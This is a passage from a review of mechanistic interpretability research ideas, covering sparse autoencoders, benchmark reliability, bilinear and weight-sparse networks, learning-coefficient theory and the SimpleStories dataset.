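Dorrell traces much of this to the training objective. Suppose an SAE represents the input (1, 1) with two latents at right angles, each with strength 1, for a total activity of 2. A single latent pointing at (1, 1) needs a strength of only 1.41, so an SAE with spare latents does better on this objective by learning the combination. In the limit, every data point can get its own latent, as a critic of *Sparsify* had warned.

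The objective also breaks up hierarchies. An ideal SAE can't keep both a latent for dogs and one for labradors, because the second would be active only when the first was. It will instead learn something like "labradors" and "dogs other than labradors". A network could therefore represent dogs in general without its SAE showing it, so feature splitting is poor evidence about the network. Dorrell's results are for an idealised form of dictionary learning, but an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 small passed the same tests when he checked 14 million pairs of latents.

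That SAE began to fail on text unlike its training data, which bears on Sharkey's question of how well SAEs generalise. It had no violations on English Wikipedia but did on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French text, a latent for French loan words was active so often that it was on whenever a latent for "as" or "like" was. Dorrell suggests using such violations, which take little compute to check, as a warning that an SAE no longer fits the data.

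Bushnaq asked whether the geometry of features reflects relations such as "every bird is an animal". *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) proposed an account of this for the vectors a model uses to score possible next tokens. They reported that the direction for a broad category is perpendicular to the directions that separate it from its subcategories, and that the members of a category form the corners of a regular shape.

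Bushnaq helped to show that this pattern is close to unavoidable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, by Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, reports the same geometry for random categories of unrelated objects. The paper's longer web version adds that an untrained model's vectors show it too, and that the vectors for joy and sadness are perpendicular, although one would expect them to be opposites.

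The cause is a preliminary rescaling that makes the token vectors nearly perpendicular. If tokens a, b and c have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the direction a + b + c is perpendicular to a − b, even if the category containing the three tokens is made up. Random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular anyway, with cosine similarities typically around 0.02. These results don't concern SAE latents, so Bushnaq's question remains open for them, but any answer would need a comparison with random directions.

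### Benchmarks and efficiency

Braun wanted a central place where people could upload SAEs and transcoders and have them evaluated, and he too suggested Neuronpedia. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which became the standard benchmark, provided something close to this for SAEs, with a set of tests and a results browser on Neuronpedia.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests and advised researchers to stop using two of them. Both measure the effect of removing the latents most closely tied to a concept. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAE was trained for longer. One of the two was also very noisy. With 50 latents removed, its average score was 0.094, and two SAEs' scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful.

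The best test uses 113 datasets to check whether a few latents are enough to classify text. Its scores averaged about 0.8, and a difference of 0.008 was reliable, but it separated variants of the same design poorly. Chanin trained four similar SAEs three times each and applied 34 measures to them. Only seven distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those measured only reconstruction. Developers often justify new SAE designs with small gains on such benchmarks, so some of the reported progress may be noise.

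Sharkey observed that Gao's fast open-source code sped up the decoder but not the encoder, which still had to compute every latent before discarding most of them. He proposed a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each input to one part of the encoder. With 16 experts of 1,000 latents each, the encoder would compute 1,000 latents and 16 routing scores instead of 16,000 latents. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE of this kind, which reconstructs activations better for the same training compute, though several experts may learn the same feature.

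### Features of the model or of the data?

Heimersheim wanted to check SAE features against a model's weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) showed why such a check matters. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of them with random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so a good measure of learned features should give it a low score.

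For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents using examples of text that activated them. It then judged whether the words marked in new examples fitted the description. In the larger models, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, while the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

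However, latents in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while most latents in random models still responded to only one or a few. A latent that is active only on the word "serendipitous" is easy to describe and scores well, but it isn't much evidence of what the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and that random networks preserve or amplify this structure. They tested the idea on a toy example with three features drawn from a Lomax distribution (the case β = 2 above) and compressed into two dimensions. They recommend comparing every SAE with one trained on a randomised model. This check is simpler than Heimersheim's. It can reveal that a score is misleading, but not which individual features the model uses.

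Sharkey hoped that the same "canonical" features would turn up in many language models, as edge detectors do in vision models. But Paulo and Belrose found that even SAEs trained on the same data learn different features.

### Practical use

An SAE could be useful even if it doesn't find a model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recoverability, interpretability and utility as separate issues.

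The best-known evidence against the usefulness of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came in 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and made SAE research a lower priority. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, simple probes trained on the model's raw activations worked better on unfamiliar kinds of prompts than probes trained on SAE latents.

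Another post in the Shallow Review catalogue acknowledges in its title that the SAE "bubble has popped" but describes the method as still promising. The DeepMind test gave probes an advantage because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. SAEs need no labels and can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers have also used latents to steer what models write, although the choice of latent matters a great deal. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes of SAE and keeping the one that works best for the task.

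## What became of the ideas about whole models, theory and data?

SAEs and transcoders describe a network piece by piece. Three ideas on the list were to explain an entire language model, starting with one small enough to explain completely.

### Explaining a whole model

Bushnaq's version has the clearest test. It uses a model trained on the synthetic children's stories that *TinyStories* (2023) introduced for very small language models. Researchers would find every rule they can in the model's weights, write the rules as Python code, and compare the code's predictions with the model's. One rule might be that "time" follows "once upon a". Another might be that if "Lily" followed "named" earlier in the story, it will follow "named" again. Any performance the code fails to reproduce would come from parts of the model that nobody understands yet.

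*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) approximated language models with simple rules about short runs of tokens. On TinyStories, the rules' top prediction matched the model's up to 79% of the time. At that rate, if disagreements were independent, the rules would match the model on ten tokens in a row only about 9% of the time. The rules also came from statistics of the training text, whereas Bushnaq wanted rules located in the weights.

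Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extracted programs from trained transformers in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. They first translated each model into a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. The literal translation grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they removed the parts that barely affected the output and replaced learned matrices with simple named operations where they could. They counted a program as faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it made the same prediction as the model at every position the model had been trained on.

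Many of the resulting programs were short and readable, such as one that counts brackets. But the tasks were algorithmic puzzles and formal languages, not stories. The method also failed on models that could not handle inputs longer than those in their training data. Nobody knows whether it would work better on a model trained on stories.

The most complete account is of a much smaller network. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with 12 possible tokens to output the most recent even number whenever it receives a plus sign. All its internal vectors have two dimensions, so the researchers could plot every step. The even numbers spread out in one region, the odd numbers bunch together in another, and the plus sign is far from both. The network's dimensions imply about 250 parameters, while the smallest story models have more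 than a million.

Sharkey suggested simplifying the input instead of the model, by explaining only the prediction a transformer makes after the first token of a text. At that position, the model can attend only to the token itself and to a start marker, whose activations are always the same. A model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens therefore has 4,096 possible inputs, compared with about 16.8 million for two tokens. Sharkey reasoned that if researchers can't explain this simplest case, they have little hope of explaining predictions on longer texts.

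Heimersheim wanted to follow features from the first layer to the last and find sparse connections between neighbouring layers. The nearest attempt on ordinary text is VPD. Braun and colleagues used it to trace selected predictions through a small language model, but they did not produce a program that could replace the model.

AI models might eventually do much of this work. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the middle layers of three small transformers, one trained on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Roman letters. In all 15 attempts, Claude's answer included the attention head that copies earlier text, but it also named English as the training language, which was wrong for two of the three models. In the study Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra had named the right language in all six attempts on similar models. Kundu concludes that Claude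 can read structures it recognises but falls back on its expectations when asked about training data.

A forum commenter questioned how much researchers would learn about GPT-4 from a full explanation of a TinyStories model, since the explanation would probably be a collection of simple rules and memorised phrases. Even so, researchers would learn something about their methods if they failed to produce one.

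### Image, speech and other networks

Sharkey also wanted a full description of AlexNet, with a label for every feature and every connection between features. AlexNet's convolutional layers slide small filters over an image, so their activations form an array of size B × C × H × W, for B images, C channels, and a grid of H rows and W columns. The proposed SAE would work as follows:

- The encoder turns this array into one of size B × D × H × W, where D is the number of latents.
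- The sparsity penalty applies to that larger array.
- The decoder turns it back into B × C × H × W.

Both parts use 1 × 1 filters, so each latent depends on all the channels at one grid position, and all positions share one dictionary. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels on a 13 × 13 grid. With 4,096 latents, the decoder would need about a million weights and apply them at each of the 169 positions.

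Transcoders are harder to adapt because a 3 × 3 filter combines nine neighbouring positions, so a transcoder that takes only one position as input cannot predict the filter's output. Sharkey noted that layers of different shapes might need a new type of transcoder.

Liv Gorton replied under the list that the SAE part of the project was already done for InceptionV1, another image classifier. Gorton had trained SAEs for all its layers and reported interpretable features throughout, including in the final layer. Gorton also mentioned a paper on the network's curve detectors. This separate work predated the list and did not provide the complete map of features and connections that Sharkey had in mind.

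Sharkey also suggested applying SAEs to Mamba and to the speech-recognition model Whisper. For Whisper, he wanted someone to continue earlier work by Ellena Reid. The survey by Barez and colleagues still lists applying SAEs to designs such as Mamba as an open problem.

### Networks that are easier to read

Another approach is to change the network so that its weights are easier to interpret. In an ordinary MLP with ReLU, the formula for the output changes whenever a neuron switches on or off. Ten neurons can produce up to 1,024 different formulas. A bilinear layer instead multiplies two linear functions of its input:

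g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If w and v are matching rows of W and V, one output is

(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀBx, where B = wvᵀ

This closed form holds for every input. B lists how strongly each pair of inputs interacts, and standard linear algebra can split its symmetric part, the only part that affects the output, into perpendicular directions u:

xᵀBx = λ₁(u₁ · x)² + λ₂(u₂ · x)² + …

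Suppose x₁ measures the presence of a word like "not" and x₂ measures negative sentiment. A neuron that multiplies them computes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) found a circuit that raises the probability of words such as "good" when a negation and a negative sentiment occur together. The circuit is in a six-layer model trained on TinyStories. Its interaction matrix has one large positive term (0.62) and one large negative term (−0.66), which is the structure of an AND gate. In an ideal gate of this kind, the two terms cancel if only one input is 1, and the output is 1 if both are.

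The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but the pattern seems common. In three language models, two directions were enough to approximate most of the output features they studied, with a correlation above 0.75 on inputs where the feature was active. In image classifiers, the main directions looked like pen strokes or the edges of clothes. Without running a digit classifier, the team could construct patterns that made it fail.

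Bilinear layers performed almost as well as conventional layers, reaching the same loss for the same training time and a slightly worse one for the same amount of data. The larger drawback is that, in deep models, researchers still need SAEs to identify which output directions to analyse, so the method depends on data.

Sharkey co-wrote the study, but the project predates the list. It began at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, and an earlier version, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), came out the month before the list. In his entry, Sharkey proposes the next step, which is to use the closed form to explain every SAE feature in a bilinear transformer.

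For a whole transformer to have such a formula, attention has to change too, as Sharkey recognised in another project idea. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, replaced the usual attention pattern with the product of two linear ones, which makes the entire model a polynomial. Six bilinear MLPs alone give it a degree of 64, so nobody can write out all the terms. They found a way to compare two such models layer by layer without writing the terms out.

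They tested the comparison on a classifier of digit photographs with a backdoor that made it label any image containing a small black diamond as a 9. Comparing the weights revealed the change, which comparing outputs on clean images missed. This bears on Sharkey's question of whether interpretability can find a backdoor without examples of the trigger. But the method needs a clean version of the model, which an auditor may not have.

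Sharkey also asked whether researchers could convert trained models into more readable forms. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) approximates ordinary MLPs with polynomials, and its quadratic approximations can be analyzed in the same way as a bilinear layer.

Another approach is to train weight-sparse transformers, forcing 98% or 99% of their weights to zero in the hope that the rest will have clear roles. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this one weight at a time in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). They set a nonzero weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and asked a language model to write short Python functions describing those places. They then restored the weight only where a function applied.

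If removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the function applies cuts that increase to 0.0001, the function recovers 90% of the effect. A weight passed if its best function recovered at least 75% and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. The function also had to apply to no more than half of the text. For one weight that passed, the function applied wherever the current word was "import" or "from".

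| Model | Weights that passed on new text | Weights that passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The comparison with dense models is more robust, since it held for four labelling models. But the percentages cover only nonzero weights sampled from MLPs, and a description shows when a weight matters, not what it computes. The functions also could not express ideas such as "this word refers to a person", and some weights may have failed for that reason.

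### The loss landscape and superposition

Three of Bushnaq's theoretical ideas concern the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of a trained network's complexity. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) falls roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the LLC. A low LLC means many nearby settings do almost equally well, so the network is simpler than its number of parameters suggests.

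Estimating the LLC of a large network is expensive, so Bushnaq proposed a cheaper lower bound based on the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The bound is half the Hessian's rank, which is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves at second order. Take a network with two parameters and this loss:

L = w₁² + w₂⁴

At the minimum, the loss curves at second order only along w₁, so the Hessian has rank 1 and the bound is 1/2. But the loss stays below ε only when w₁ is within about ε^(1/2) of zero and w₂ is within about ε^(1/4). The volume of this region is proportional to the product of the two, ε^(3/4), so the true LLC is 3/4. The bound doesn't account for w₂ because w₂ affects the loss only at fourth order. Bushnaq asked how much adding higher-order terms would help in real networks.

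The gap can be large. For example, if the loss is the sum of the fourth powers of 1,000 parameters, the bound is 0 and the LLC is 250. A low rank would still be informative, because a direction without second-order curvature adds at most 1/4 to the LLC instead of 1/2. Bushnaq hoped such directions could help researchers split language models into simpler parts.

Real networks also have directions that are almost flat. For the loss w₁² + 0.000001w₂², the rank is 2 and the LLC is 1, but w₂ has practically no effect when data or numerical precision is limited. Another of Bushnaq's ideas was to extend the theory to such cases.

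The third idea concerns a "behavioural" LLC, which counts only parameter settings that preserve the network's outputs. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 to the correct answers to two questions, swapping those probabilities changes its outputs but not its total loss. The behavioural LLC is therefore at least as high as the ordinary one, and Bushnaq wanted to know how much the two differ in practice.

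He also wanted to extend the theory of computation in superposition from true-or-false variables to real numbers. With inputs of 0 or 1, a neuron can compute "x₁ and x₂" as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A network can pack many such gates into few neurons by connecting each neuron to a random selection of inputs, then averaging the outputs of the neurons connected to both x₁ and x₂. If x₁ and x₇ are on but x₂ is off, the few of those neurons that are also connected to x₇ add a small error, which a later layer can round to zero.

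Rounding doesn't work for real numbers, because a small difference may be part of the answer. The gate also doesn't generally return the product of two real numbers. With x₁ = x₂ = 0.6, it returns 0.2 instead of 0.36.

A later theoretical model, circuits in superposition, describes how one network could contain many small circuits, with each computation spread over several neurons for redundancy. As further projects, Heimersheim proposed training toy networks to see whether they learn this scheme, and Bushnaq suggested looking for it in language models by checking whether transcoder latents in the same circuit are active together.

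A search found no published value of the Hessian bound for a large language model and no measured comparison of the two LLCs. It also found no work linking the LLC to the number of gates in superposition, no estimate of feature sparsity that avoids SAEs, no complete description of AlexNet, and no full account of a language model's first token position. Someone may still have tried these ideas.

### A better collection of stories

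The only engineering idea on the list was to make a better version of TinyStories, whose stories were repetitive and contained stray characters. Braun proposed it and credited the idea to Noa Nabeshima. He wanted a new dataset and a set of small models trained on it, partly so that researchers would have a language model they could fully reverse-engineer.

Both now exist. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) released about two million stories each in English and Japanese, along with models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters. Braun and Nabeshima are co-authors, and Braun and Anthropic funded the work. The paper does not cite the list, but it carries out Braun's proposal closely.

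The team used GPT-4o-mini to write the stories. Each prompt specified a theme (such as responsibility), a topic (secret societies), a style (lyric writing) and a narrative device (inner monologue). It also set the first letter and part of speech of the opening word, to vary how the stories began. In TinyStories, 59% of stories contain "once upon a time", while the most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5%.

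The prompts also serve as labels for the stories, but the labels are not always reliable. When GPT-4o-mini had to pick a story's label from the full set of options, it got the topic right 49% of the time but the style only 14.5% of the time.

An AI judge rated stories from the larger SimpleStories models above those from a TinyStories model with 68 million parameters. Much of this advantage may come from how the SimpleStories models split text into tokens. They use a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens instead of about 50,000, and this change alone raised the 35-million-parameter model's coherence score by 26.7 points out of 100. Finke and colleagues did not build a matching vocabulary for TinyStories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training stories.

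They also trained a one-layer bilinear model on each dataset and identified which next tokens each input token promotes most strongly. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link was from the start marker to "once", and 6 to 10% of the strongest links involved stray characters. The SimpleStories model had learned fewer stock phrases. This analysis leaves out attention, but it resembles Sharkey's proposal to explain the first token position.

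Other researchers have since used SimpleStories for interpretability work. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied two models that Drori had trained on it. In the sparse model, they examined a neuron that looks like a simple detector of speech verbs such as "whispered". Some of its input weights respond to speech verbs, while others suppress the neuron on verbs such as "thought" and "believed" or respond to punctuation. They analysed the 20 strongest of its 86 nonzero input weights. The other 66 had effects too small to measure.
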